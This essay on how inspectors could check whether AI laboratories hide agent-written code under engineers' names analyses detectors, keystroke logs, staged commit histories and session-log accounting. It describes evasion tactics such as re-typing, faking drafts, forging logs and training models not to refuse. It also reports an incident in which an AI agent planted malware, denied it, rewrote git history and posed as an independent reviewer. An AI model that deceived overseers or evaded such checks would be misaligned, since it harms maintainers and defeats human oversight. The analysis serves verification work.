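The inspector also has to know the base rate to judge how far to trust a flag, but the base rate is roughly what the inspection is meant to find out.

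Scores can still help inspectors decide where to look first. If they reviewed only the 1 per cent of commits that the 32-feature detector scored highest, about 32 in 100 would be agents' work, compared with 6 in 100 commits chosen at random. They would find only about 5 per cent of all agent commits. Ghaleb found a similar pattern among the pull requests that his dataset labelled human. Of the 87 that his detector scored above 0.9, 39.1 per cent contained explicit marks of AI tools, compared with 5 per cent overall, even though he had removed those marks before running the detector. He read the 40 highest-scoring pull requests himself and found that 14 disclosed AI use and 10 were inconclusive.

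Some of a laboratory's staff would probably be falsely flagged more often than others. Long commit messages raise the score, so an engineer who documents changes carefully would be flagged repeatedly, and those flags together would look like stronger evidence than they are. People's commit messages have also been getting longer since 2020, so this problem may grow.

### Estimating the share

To enforce a limit on the share of work that agents do, like the 20 per cent cap in the earlier example, an inspector needs to know the total share, not prove who wrote any one commit. Errors that make individual flags unreliable matter much less in a total if the inspector knows how often they occur.

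Let *s* be the true share of agent commits, *r* the recall and *p* the false-positive rate. The flagged share *f* consists of the agent commits that the detector catches and the human commits that it flags by mistake:

*f* = *r* × *s* + *p* × (1 − *s*)

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*f* − *p*) / (*r* − *p*)

If the detector flags 15 per cent of a laboratory's human-attributed commits, the estimate is (0.15 − 0.063) / (0.497 − 0.063), or about 20 per cent. With 10,000 independent commits, the sampling error would be only about ±1.6 percentage points. With 200 commits, perhaps one engineer's output over some months, it would be about ±11 points, so the method is of little use for judging individuals.

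Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, used this formula on a large scale. Their examples of human code were Python functions mostly from 2018, before capable code models existed. They made matching AI examples by having one model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description. Their detector had an AUC of 0.964 on functions held back from training. They ran it on 31 million functions from GitHub, corrected the result for its errors, and estimated that AI had written 30.1 per cent of Python functions by US contributors by December 2024. Microsoft and Google were reporting similar shares for their own code at the time.

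The agreement is encouraging, though the companies' figures covered different code and probably counted AI use differently. Daniotti and colleagues measured their error rates on functions that three OpenAI models wrote from neat descriptions, but programmers in 2024 also used other models and edited the output. The formula corrects for errors only at the measured rates, so its estimate could be off if the rates were different for those programmers' code.

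Small changes in those rates have large effects, as the following table shows for a detector that flags 15 per cent of commits.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Estimated share by agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.497 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 0.497 | 3% | 26% |
| 0.497 | 10% | 13% |
| 0.30 | 6.3% | 37% |

These estimates all come from the same flags, yet they range from well below a 20 per cent cap to far above it. If the false-positive rate were above 15 per cent, the formula would give a negative share.

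Real error rates shift by more than this. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, the published figures imply that the 32-feature detector flagged about 0.5 per cent of Claude Code's commits and 0.4 per cent of people's. The formula would then divide by the difference between these rates, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point before rounding, so it could give almost any answer.

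*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied an existing code detector, at its default threshold, to eight well-known projects. The detector marked 82.16 per cent of the code in Go-github, a library maintained by Google, as likely AI-written in 2021, and 69.62 per cent in 2025. Copilot had only just appeared in preview in 2021, so AI can't have written four-fifths of the library by then. Many of these results must be false positives, caused by something else about the code. The researchers had no code of known authorship from these projects to correct the error rates, and they call their results a proxy.

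An inspector could try to avoid this by measuring the false-positive rate on a laboratory's own commits from before it used agents. That would be a sensible start, but people's habits have changed since then. Horikawa and colleagues found that detectors separate agents' commits more easily from human commits of 2023 and 2024 than from current ones. A rate measured on old commits would therefore probably be too low, and the inspector would overestimate the agents' share, which would count against an honest laboratory.

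Recall is easier for a laboratory to manipulate. An inspector would naturally measure it on the laboratory's signed agent commits. If the hidden agent commits have short messages in the engineers' own style, the detector will catch fewer of them than the inspector assumes, and the inspector will underestimate the share of commits that agents wrote. In the last row of the table, agents wrote 37 per cent of the commits, but an inspector who wrongly assumed a recall of 0.497 would report 20 per cent, which is exactly the laboratory's cap.

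To get usable rates, inspectors would need recent commits of certain authorship from the same laboratory, including work by its internal models and code that people had written under observation. They would have to repeat this every few months as the models changed. Even then, I expect the estimate would distinguish a 10 per cent share from a 60 per cent one, but not 18 per cent from 22.

### The absence of earlier drafts

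People usually write code in stages, with false starts and corrections, whereas copied code arrives complete. University teachers have been using this difference to find students who hand in AI-written work, and they have better records to work from than most inspectors would.

*Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a large C programming course at Purdue University. Students work on a university server, which automatically commits their code whenever they compile it against the course's tests. The system flags any commit that adds at least 30 new lines at a rate of 15 or more lines a minute, which is more consistent with pasting than typing. It also checks whether the time from first commit to final submission is too short for the assignment, and whether the code uses advanced language features that the course hasn't taught. It adds these signals into a suspicion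 score, which staff use to decide whose history to read.

In spring 2026, three staff members read the histories of the students with the highest suspicion scores and agreed on which showed strong evidence of AI use. They flagged 267 of the 584 students who had taken the first midterm. The flagged students averaged 61.9 per cent in supervised exams, against 73.5 per cent for the others. The gap doesn't prove that any particular student used AI, since weaker students may also work in ways that look suspicious. The average suspicion score was close to zero in 2020 and 2022, before good coding assistants were widely available, which suggests that the system seldom flags ordinary student work.

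Racovan and colleagues found that intermediate versions often revealed more than the final submission. Some students' scores rose during an assignment and dropped sharply just before the deadline, usually because the students deleted the parts that looked suspicious. But pasting in a draft from a separate editor produces the same bursts of text as pasting from a chatbot. Among the 150 highest scorers, staff dropped four cases, some because the sudden blocks of text had come from the assignment description. The system's makers insist on human review for this reason.

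Horváth (2026), in *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education*, measured how much commit history helps with the related question of whether a piece of work fits a particular student's other work. Using the finished code alone gave an average AUC of 0.556, close to guessing. Adding the timing, number and size of commits raised it to 0.752. Horváth regards this as a help to teachers' judgement, not as proof of authorship, and did not test students who were deliberately disguising their work.

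These results would not easily carry over to an ordinary company repository. Purdue's server takes snapshots automatically, but many programmers commit once when the work is finished, or squash their drafts before anyone else sees them.

Commit counts on GitHub are a weak signal of agent authorship. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports a median of one commit in agents' pull requests and two in people's. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that the number of commits is the largest structural difference between the two groups. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports only limited differences, with agents making slightly more commits than people in the later stages of projects. Even if the medians in the first paper are right, at least half of human pull requests contain no more than two commits, so the engineer's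 forty lines would not look unusual in a single commit.

Large commits are easier to question. If an engineer commits 3,000 lines of new training code at once, and no earlier version exists on any branch, server or backup, an inspector has good reason to ask how they wrote it. The engineer could say they kept drafts on a laptop and deleted them, which would be hard to disprove, but that explanation would be less believable by the tenth such commit.

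A regulator could improve the evidence by adopting Purdue's arrangement. Engineers have to run training code to test it, usually on the company's machines, so a laboratory could be required to keep a snapshot of each version its machines run. Missing drafts would then be stronger evidence of copying, since nobody would have to remember to save them. An honest engineer's snapshots would normally include several broken or partial versions, while copied code would tend to work the first time it ran under the engineer's name. An evader who knew about the snapshots would have to fake drafts by editing the code in stages, which takes much longer than copying it.

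## Re-typing agent code by hand

An engineer who re-types an agent's code reads it from a second window, a phone or a printout and types it into the editor. If the engineer in the earlier example had pasted the agent's forty lines, a log of the editor's activity would show them arriving all at once. Re-typing them produces about 1,600 key presses over several minutes, which at first glance looks like ordinary programming.

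Re-typed code is the same as the agent's output, apart from typing errors and any names the engineer changes. It still matches any stored copy of that output, and detectors that examine only finished commits will score it the same as pasted code. Re-typing therefore helps an evader only against inspectors who can see how text enters the editor but not what the agents produced.

Snapshots would also show a re-typed file growing over successive versions. But its early versions tend to fail because half the file is missing or a name is misspelt, whereas a person working out the same code themselves would also have tried ideas that didn't work.

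### Composing and transcribing

Keystroke logging records each key press and its time. Writing researchers use these logs to distinguish composing, in which people work out what to say as they type, from transcribing, in which they copy a finished text. They divide the typing into bursts, each of which ends when the writer pauses for at least two seconds or goes back to change something.

According to *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026), people who are composing pause for one to five seconds to plan, type quickly for about a clause, and then delete or rewrite some of it. They tend to slow down before difficult passages. People who are transcribing keep a steadier pace because their speed depends mostly on how well they type. Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company with an interest in this kind of verification.

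Programmers often change existing code, which is closer to editing than to drafting. In a 2018 study for the testing organisation ETS, Deane et al. found that people editing text paused for a very long time before jumping to another place in it, and typed very little there. An engineer fixing a slow training run would probably do the same, and return to some places several times as the tests failed. Someone re-typing the agent's fix also has to visit all three files, but can visit each one once and start typing immediately.

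The clearest measurements come from essays. In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) collected argumentative essays that online workers had written in up to 30 minutes, before ChatGPT was released. They chose 500 good ones, averaging 365 words, and had other workers type them out word for word.

| Average per essay | Composed | Transcribed |
|---|---|---|
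| Length of pauses over 0.2 seconds | 1.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Total time in pauses over 2 seconds | 1,009 seconds | 508 seconds |
| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Share of typed text kept | 82% | 95% |

The transcribers paused more often in the middle of words, probably because they had to look back at the source. A model trained on 70 per cent of the logs made three mistakes on the remaining 300. Its mistakes included composers who made almost no insertions. An engineer who plans a function on paper before typing it could look much the same.

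### How often the detectors are wrong

Three errors in 300 is a best case, because everyone did a similar task and the model was trained on examples of that task. Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, asked 69 Korean students to write some answers themselves, paraphrase ChatGPT's answers to other questions, and re-type a third set of its answers exactly. When tested on students who were not in the training data, the detectors recognised 94 to 100 per cent of the re-typed answers, depending on the method, but only 71 to 87 per cent of the paraphrased ones. They also classed 5 to 17 per cent of the students' own answers as copied or paraphrased.

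The paraphrasing result matters here because an engineer can rename variables or reorder steps while typing. Detectors can also lose accuracy when the difficulty of the task changes. When Roh and colleagues trained detectors on easy questions and tested them on demanding ones, or the reverse, detectors that used the timing of individual keys fell below 72 per cent accuracy. Those that used pauses and bursts were 81 to 87 per cent accurate.

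*Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with unfamiliar data. The team's best detector reached an F1 score of 0.91 on re-typed ChatGPT answers when it had trained on answers from the same collection. They then trained a detector on two older keystroke collections and tested it on their own collection. It gave nearly every sample the same label, so it was wrong about 95 per cent of one kind of writing and 1 per cent of the other. An inspector who trained a detector on students' essays and applied it to engineers' code would be using it on data that differed much more from its training data.

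Duolingo's at-home English test blocks pasting, so anyone using a chatbot's answer has to type it. Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, trained a detector on 12,000 writing samples from real test sessions in which the company's proctors had confirmed outside help, and 126,000 samples from clean sessions. At a setting that flagged 1 per cent of the clean samples, the detector caught 41 per cent of the copied ones.

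That is much worse than the result for essays that people had transcribed on request, but still better than what detectors achieve from commits alone. At the 5.9 per cent base rate in the commit test by Horikawa and colleagues, about 72 per cent of flags would be correct with these error rates, compared with 33 per cent for the best commit detector. The samples came from only five minutes of writing, and an inspector could examine months of an engineer's typing. But the samples were prose rather than code, and the labels missed anyone the proctors had failed to catch.

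The detector also wrongly flagged about 2.8 per cent of clean samples from Eastern Asia but only 0.2 per cent of those from Northern America. Niu and colleagues consider the regional differences small, since at least 97 per cent of honest people passed in every large region. But an honest test taker in Eastern Asia was about 12 times as likely to be flagged as one in Northern America, and in an international inspection that disparity would quickly lead to a diplomatic complaint.

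Human review catches only some of these mistakes. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee planted fake copy-typing alerts in real Duolingo exam sessions without telling the proctors (*When Machines Mislead*, 2025). According to ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026), the proctors accepted half of the fake alerts. After Duolingo redesigned the screen and told proctors to look for independent evidence in the video, the proctors rejected 71 per cent of them. Inspectors would need the same instruction, but an engineer's keystroke log usually comes without a video to check.

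### Evidence from programmers

There is much less evidence about code. Davalos and Zhang (2026) write in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* that no earlier peer-reviewed study had tested whether timing can reveal AI-written code inserted into a program. They began with 5.1 million keystrokes from 487 students in a 2019 programming course, before capable AI assistants existed. The students typed in short bursts, with a median of six characters. Only 0.2 per cent of the 1,331 records contained an insertion of more than 100 characters.

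Large pastes are easy to see against students' ordinary typing. No public dataset records programmers pasting in nearly a whole solution and lightly editing it, so Davalos and Zhang simulated them. Their classifier identified the simulated cases almost perfectly and mistook one of 219 real programming records for one. But it relies on detecting unusually large insertions, which re-typing removes. They acknowledge that re-typing at a natural pace would defeat detectors that rely on timing alone.

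The pause and revision patterns that distinguish composed essays from transcribed ones might also distinguish composed code from re-typed code. The difference could be larger for code, since programmers stop to run tests and read error messages. But professional programmers move blocks of their own code around and let the editor complete long names, so their keystroke logs are messier than an essay writer's. Nobody appears to have measured the error rate of detecting re-typed agent code this way.

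A small experiment at the University of Hawai'i at Mānoa gives some idea of what an inspector might see. *PasteTrace* (McDonald, Robertson and Peruma, 2025) describes an editor for beginners' programming courses that records every edit and flags text pasted from elsewhere. The researchers allowed students to plagiarise and received 24 submissions, two of them empty. The automatic check would miss code that a student typed from a reference. However, when the researchers replayed one student's edits as an animation, the program appeared linearly, as if the student were just typing it out. The student said they had followed a YouTube video of someone writing the same program.

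The replay was persuasive because the student also explained where the code came from. On its own, a straight line in the replay would fit several honest explanations, such as an engineer translating an algorithm from a published paper or typing up a solution from a whiteboard. Under an authorship rule, those would count as human work, but a reviewer couldn't tell them from retyped agent output using only a log of key presses.

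Counting key presses doesn't help either. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes a first programming course that permitted AI and required students to explain their code in interviews. Compared with students in an earlier term, they pasted more characters per submission in about the same number of pastes, but they typed as much and spent as long on their assignments. The researchers suggest students kept working with the code because they had to prepare for the interviews.

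### The impostor at Amazon

In December 2025, news sites reported that delayed keystrokes had exposed a North Korean who was working for Amazon while pretending to be in the United States. Underhill (2025), in *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*, describes the person as an apparently US-based remote systems administrator and says a delay of 110 milliseconds gave them away. According to PC Gamer's *Keystroke lag alerts Amazon security staff*, this was how long a key press on the company laptop took to reach Amazon's head office in Seattle. It should have taken comfortably under 100 milliseconds from within the United States.

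So Amazon's clue was distance, and it learned nothing from the typing rhythm. The delay was also small enough that an ordinary network fault could probably cause one like it. PC Gamer credits the story to a Bloomberg interview with Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer. Schmidt said the company found the impostor only because it was already looking for North Korean workers. Like a detector's flag, the delay was a reason to investigate someone.

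An engineer who re-types an agent's code at their own desk causes no such delay. Input timing would be more useful if somebody else did the typing. Niu and colleagues also built a system that compares keystrokes and mouse movements to detect when one person, such as a paid helper, takes exams under different names. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, it linked 89 per cent of the pairs of sessions that came from the same person. If a laboratory employed typists to enter agents' code under several engineers' accounts, a similar system might link the accounts that shared a typist.

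### Who keeps the log

All of these methods need a log that covers every way text can enter a program and that the people under suspicion can't alter. Exam software meets the first condition by blocking copy and paste, which would make ordinary programming very tedious. Mehta and colleagues assume the second. In their model, students can change how they type but can't tamper with the logging.

In a company, whether that assumption is safe depends on who is cheating. The employer's log is independent evidence if one engineer re-types code without the employer's knowledge, but a laboratory that is itself evading a limit controls the log, just as it would control Git AI's notes.

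The laboratory could even generate keystroke records without anyone typing. Mehta and colleagues tested their three detectors on artificial records, and two accepted more than 93 per cent of them as genuine. After retraining on these forgeries, both caught every one, but this shows only that they could recognise that kind of forgery. *Detecting Plagiarism based on the Creation Process*, a 2016 study of logs from programming editors, points out that forging a log takes much more work than altering the finished code, unless software generates the log. A company with capable coding agents would have little trouble writing such software.

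Sending inspectors a fingerprint of each log wouldn't help here, because it can't prove that a person pressed the keys. A log that the laboratory controls is therefore useful mainly when it counts against the laboratory. Inspectors can take a log seriously if it shows an engineer pasting 3,000 lines, but they can learn very little from one full of natural-looking typing.

Scher suggests putting employee-monitoring software on the work devices of high-risk organisations, with inspectors overseeing it. Companies and government agencies already use similar software, but oversight by outsiders would be new. Where that isn't enough, Scher suggests secure rooms where researchers have no personal devices. Re-typing would then be harder to hide, because the agent's output would have to appear on a monitored screen.

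Keystroke monitoring is intrusive because a full log includes passwords and private messages, and a record of which keys people pressed and when can help identify them, as Duolingo's system shows. Condrey proposes rounding the timing to the nearest 5 milliseconds or so, which would blur the fine detail that identifies a typist but preserve the long pauses that indicate planning. Condrey has estimated the privacy gain with a model but hasn't yet measured it.

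Davalos and Zhang's method is less invasive. It can work from snapshots, taken up to 45 seconds apart, that record how much text changed but not the text itself. These are enough to reveal a large paste, but they don't distinguish re-typed code from other typing, so inspectors who want to catch re-typing need the more invasive log.

They would also need to know whom it misjudges. Condrey lists people writing in a second language, people with motor impairments, users of screen readers, and anyone who is tired or under stress. Davalos and Zhang recommend telling people in advance what the software records, letting them see the same evidence as their accusers, treating a flag as the start of a conversation, and measuring false alarms for different groups before using the system. Their recommendations were written for students, and an engineer facing a criminal penalty would need at least as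 much protection.

Logging may also discourage some people from cheating. Roh and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which programming students had to submit keystroke logs with their code. The students reported less temptation to plagiarise, and the rate of plagiarism fell slightly, but some were more anxious and worried about their privacy. A laboratory whose managers ordered the cheating would probably be harder to deter.

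### How long re-typing takes

The main burden on the evader is the time it takes to re-type the code. At 50 words a minute, counting five characters to a word, a person types 250 characters a minute. Re-typing 1,000 lines that average 40 characters would take 160 minutes without corrections. At the same rate, the forty lines in the opening example would take about six and a half minutes, hardly more than pasting them and writing a commit message, while the 8,770 lines in the disputed open-tv pull request would take more than 23 hours.

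Fifty words a minute is a reasonable average. In a study by Dhakal and colleagues that Condrey cites, 168,000 people averaged 52 words a minute, with a standard deviation of about 25. Someone one standard deviation faster, at 77 words a minute, would need 104 minutes to type the 1,000 lines. Someone one standard deviation slower would need almost five hours. Engineers probably type faster than the general public, so times in the lower half of that range are more likely.

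Correcting mistakes would add only about 15 minutes. The transcribers in the study by Crossley and colleagues kept about 95 per cent of what they typed. At that rate, a person would type about 1,900 extra characters and press a key to delete each one. The added time would be less if the typing speed already allows for mistakes.

Code can be slower or faster to re-type than prose. It contains brackets, underscores and other symbols that are slower to type, and a single wrong character can stop a program from running. The students whose logs Davalos and Zhang analysed had a median gap of 176 milliseconds between keys, compared with 112 to 144 for the people who wrote prose in their other data. If that ratio held for re-typing, the 160 minutes would become roughly 195 to 250. But those students were beginners composing their own programs. An experienced engineer's editor fills in indentation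 and closing brackets and can complete a long name after a few letters, so many of the 40,000 characters would need no key press.

The effect of re-typing on a whole laboratory depends on how much code it has to disguise. Few people could compose 1,000 lines of working training code in 160 minutes, so a keystroke log in which an engineer does so repeatedly, with hardly any deletions, is suspicious whatever the typing rhythm. Typing at a believable pace would avoid this suspicion, but the engineer would lose much of the time the agent had saved.

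## Staging a human-looking series of edits

Staged editing splits an agent's finished code into smaller changes, committed over hours or days under an engineer's name. This creates the earlier drafts that copied code lacks, so the repository appears to show work in progress, with a first version, a correction or two and some tidying.

Staging also hides the differences in message length and change size that the detectors rely on. In the data that Horikawa and colleagues collected, the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median human commit from the same months changed 21. A typical agent commit split into three parts is therefore about the size of ordinary human work, and each part needs only a short message. The detectors also had no dates or times, so they couldn't assess whether a series of commits could plausibly be a week's work.

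A staged history contains many more claims than a pasted file does. It might imply, for example, that a certain version existed on Monday, that it crashed, and that the engineer found the cause on Tuesday. If none of this happened, other records from the same week may contradict the staged history.

### Dates and identifying codes

The dates in a repository are weak evidence of when the work was done. Git takes the name and time on each commit from the programmer's computer, and the programmer can change both. The server hosting the repository can keep its own log of when commits arrived. If five commits dated Monday to Thursday all arrived on Thursday morning, an inspector has only the programmer's word for the earlier dates. Honest programmers also upload several days' work at once, so the late arrival would mean little unless the laboratory had to upload work daily.

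Git calculates each commit's hash from its contents and the hash of the commit before it, so altering an early commit changes the hashes of all the later ones. A test server that recorded which commits it tested will still have the old hashes, and an inspector may find a test of a commit that no longer exists in the repository. This mismatch is common in honest projects, because programmers often tidy their commits before review. It becomes serious if the server also kept the files and they contain the finished code on a day when the official history shows that work had barely begun.

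### Checking five commits against two lists

Suppose the agent in the opening example finishes its forty-line change at 1 p.m. on Monday, and the laboratory records it as five commits ending on Thursday. An inspector gets a list of test runs and a list of experiments from servers that the engineer can't edit. The experiment list includes a fingerprint of the files each job used.

| Commit | Recorded time | Message | Test runs | Experiments |
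|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday, 10:00 | Measure time spent loading data | Passed, Monday | None |
| 2 | Monday, 16:00 | Load the next batch in the background | None | None |
| 3 | Tuesday, 11:00 | Fix crash on the last batch | Passed, Tuesday | None |
| 4 | Wednesday, 15:00 | Use 8 loaders, the fastest setting tried | Passed, Wednesday | None |
| 5 | Thursday, 10:00 | Tidy up; steps now 10% faster | Passed, Thursday | One job, Monday, 14:00: 10% faster |

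Commit 1 looks normal. Commit 2 crashes as soon as the inspector runs it, because it calls a function that first appears in commit 3. This alone is a weak reason for suspicion, since people often commit broken code at the end of the day.

Commit 3 is harder to explain. It supposedly fixes a crash on the last batch of data, but the code in commit 2 couldn't have started. The engineer might have run a different version on a laptop and never saved it. Commit 4 implies that somebody timed at least two settings, but the experiment list contains no such jobs. The engineer could have done that on a laptop too, though it would be strange to tune code meant for a large cluster that way.

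Commit 5 has the worst problem. The job that measured the 10 per cent gain ran on Monday afternoon, and its fingerprint matches the files that the engineer supposedly finished on Thursday. An honest engineer might have written everything on Monday and split it up to help reviewers. That would explain the fingerprint, but it would not explain a message on Wednesday about settings tried, or a bug fixed on Tuesday. The inspector can now ask the laboratory where the code that ran at 2 p.m. on Monday came from.

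The laboratory could avoid some of these contradictions by running the missing experiments, but that would use computing time and add real entries to the list, and Monday's job would still be on it. To hide the agent's work, the laboratory has to remove real records as well as invent false ones, and removing them is much harder if someone else keeps the list.

Inspectors can also compare upload times with the engineer's absences. If the engineer was on a flight when commit 4 arrived, somebody or something else probably uploaded it. A scheduled upload or a wrongly set clock could be an innocent explanation, so inspectors should check the server's timestamp before the commit's.

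The five commits also contain no abandoned attempts, such as a faster file format that turned out not to help, and no reverted changes. Many programmers delete their failures before sharing work, so a clean repository is normal. An experiment list in which every idea worked the first time would be much stranger, because failed jobs still use chips. Later corrections are also normal for agents' code. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1 per cent of merged Claude Code pull requests underwent further changes, including bug fixes.

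An inspector can make ten comparisons between five commits and two lists. A laboratory that staged 30 such changes a month would have to pass 300 comparisons. If it had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing each one, it would have a 90 per cent chance of getting a single change past the inspector but a 5 per cent chance of getting all 30 past.

Honest laboratories also make mistakes in their records. If one in a hundred comparisons of their records showed a conflict, an inspector would find about three conflicts a month and no cheating. Inspectors would have to measure how often honest records conflict, perhaps on work that the limit doesn't cover and that nobody has a reason to fake. They should also look at the direction of the errors, because carelessness should produce errors of all kinds, while staging should repeatedly produce finished code that predates the edits supposed to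 have produced it.

### What forgers get wrong

Science and accounting provide better evidence about invented records than software does, because investigators there have caught forgers and published the details. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2021) examined 526 clinical trials submitted to a medical journal. He found false data in 6 of the 373 trials (2 per cent) for which he had only summary figures, and in 67 of the 153 (44 per cent) for which he had each patient's data.

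The journal didn't choose at random which trials had to supply patients' data, so the difference overstates how much the extra data helped. But it is still large enough to encourage inspectors. A commit history is like the summary, and the lists of tests and experiments are like the patients' data.

Forgers often make each entry believable but overlook habits that real people share. In *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2021) examined data on 13,488 car insurance policies whose holders had supposedly reported their own mileage. The distances driven were spread almost evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, with none higher, whereas real drivers cluster around typical distances and a few drive much further. The later readings also lacked the round numbers that people tend to give when reporting mileage.

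Accounting forgers may also reveal which checks they were trying to avoid. *I've Got Your Number* (Nigrini, 1999) describes an official in the Arizona treasurer's office who issued 23 fraudulent cheques worth nearly $2 million. Most were for slightly under $100,000, probably because larger sums attracted more scrutiny. More than 90 per cent of the amounts began with 7, 8 or 9, compared with about 15 per cent in many ordinary accounts. A laboratory that knew inspectors looked harder at commits above a certain size might similarly produce a cluster of commits just below that size.

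A capable model would probably avoid these errors. It could copy the spacing of an engineer's real commits, their usual message length and even their typical mistakes. An early test of forgery was less successful. *Large Language Model Advanced Data Analysis Abuse to Create a Fake Data Set in Medical Research* (Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare, 2023) describes using GPT-4 to invent a data set for a trial of two eye operations. Statisticians who examined the data for *Nature* found patients whose names didn't fit their recorded sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no relation between eyesight before and after surgery.

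That model is more than three years old, and current agents can look for such errors in their own work and correct them. Checking a repository for statistical oddities will therefore catch only careless forgers. But better writing doesn't help a model alter a list on a server it can't reach, or change the day an experiment ran. The studies also cover only forgers who were caught, so they can't show how many succeeded.

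### A model that rewrote its own history

In July 2026 an AI agent rewrote a repository's history without being asked, to hide what it had done. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could break into a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, gave them internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agent in the most serious run was Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model.

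The agent wrongly concluded that it could get into the network through a real open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. It opened a pull request that combined a working bug fix with hidden malware. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the maintainer. The Hacker News reported in *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) that the agent denied the accusation and rewrote the branch's history. It also edited earlier posts and, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, said it had included the malware by accident.

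The agent then used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of its reasoning that Willison reproduces, it planned to wait a few minutes so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It also posted a fake automated notice saying the pull request had been approved.

Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt himself when two accounts disagreed with him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer closed the pull request.

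AISI discovered the agent's activity separately on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious pull request and stopped the tests within an hour. They then used automated scans and expert reading to review all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages according to Gooding in *UK Cyber Test*. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

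Rewriting the branch didn't affect Demir's public warning, the network monitoring or the transcripts of the agent's run. The transcripts showed which accounts the agent controlled and why it had timed the second comment as it did. An inspector with only the final branch and the discussion would have seen a contributor apologising for a mistake and what looked like an independent user vouching for the code. A staged history with approvals from colleagues could mislead an inspector in the same way, since the approvals may be false too.

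A laboratory evading a limit would have advantages that this agent lacked. It could use real employees' accounts instead of invented ones and tell a model exactly what to fake. It would also hold the transcripts itself. AISI noticed the problem through an unusual network connection three days after the activity began, but a laboratory staging commits on its own servers would not need Tor.

The Hacker News reported that the agent in this incident also studied the project's commit history to estimate when the maintainer would be online. An agent that can do that can probably work out when a particular engineer usually commits.

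Even an inspector who obtained the transcripts would need to read them carefully. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated repeats of the test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets weren't real people. They warn that such reasoning could make monitoring harder. Inspectors should therefore give more weight to what an agent did, such as dividing a finished file into five dated parts, than to its explanation.

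Models may also become less willing to help. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that newer models began the same attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the test with them. A model might likewise refuse to invent a work history, and its refusal would remain in the session log. But the laboratories subject to a limit train their own models and could train one not to refuse.

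### Labour and delay

Staging takes little human labour if an agent prepares the parts and writes the messages. If the engineer spends three minutes on each of the five commits in the example, the relay time is 15 minutes. Re-typing the same forty lines would be quicker, but re-typing time grows with the length of the code, while staging time depends mostly on the number of commits.

The larger drawback is delay. The agent finished on Monday at 1 p.m., and the official history ends on Thursday at 10 a.m., almost three days later. Nobody has to work during those days, but the laboratory can't openly use the code. If it starts a training run with the finished version on Tuesday, the job's fingerprint will match code that doesn't officially exist yet, as Monday's experiment did. The laboratory has to wait until Thursday to keep its records consistent.

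Staging slows a long series of dependent experiments far more than a broad search through separate ideas. Suppose an agent takes two hours over each of ten changes, and each depends on the result of the last. Without staging, it can finish them all in 20 hours. If each also needs three working days of staged history before the next can begin, the ten take more than 30 working days, or over six weeks. Ten unrelated changes could be staged in parallel under ten engineers' names and all be ready in about three days, although the amount each engineer could believably produce limits how many changes can go through this way.

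A laboratory might try to escape the delay by letting its agents work ahead on a hidden copy of the code while the official history followed behind. The hidden work would still need experiments, which would appear in the computing records unless the laboratory could keep inspectors away from those records. In six weeks, an agent working day and night at two hours a change would finish about 500 changes, while the official history would have reached only about the tenth. A model trained with the hidden code would depend on hundreds of changes missing from the official repository, so an inspector who tried to reproduce part of the training from the official code could get a different result.

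## Comparing human-attributed code with model logs, experiments and working hours

Copying, re-typing and staging all falsify the repository's record of who wrote the code, but the model still had to run on somebody's chips. The service that ran it could keep a session log and a count of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An inspector can therefore start from the agents' output instead of the repository and trace where all of it went.

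### Accounting for the agents' output

Suppose a laboratory's session logs show that its agents generated 2.0 million lines of code in a quarter. The laboratory declares that it committed 0.3 million of them as agent work and discarded 1.2 million. That leaves 0.5 million lines that it hasn't explained. In general, if agents generated *G* lines, and the laboratory declared *D* and discarded *X*, the unexplained remainder is

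*R* = *G* − *D* − *X*

In the same quarter, the repository gained 0.6 million lines under people's names. If these included all the unexplained lines, agents wrote 83 per cent of the human-attributed code. Agents would then have written 0.8 million of the 0.9 million lines committed, or 89 per cent, although the laboratory had declared only 33 per cent.

The 83 per cent is an upper limit because engineers might have put some of the missing lines into throwaway scripts or into projects that the inspector didn't count.

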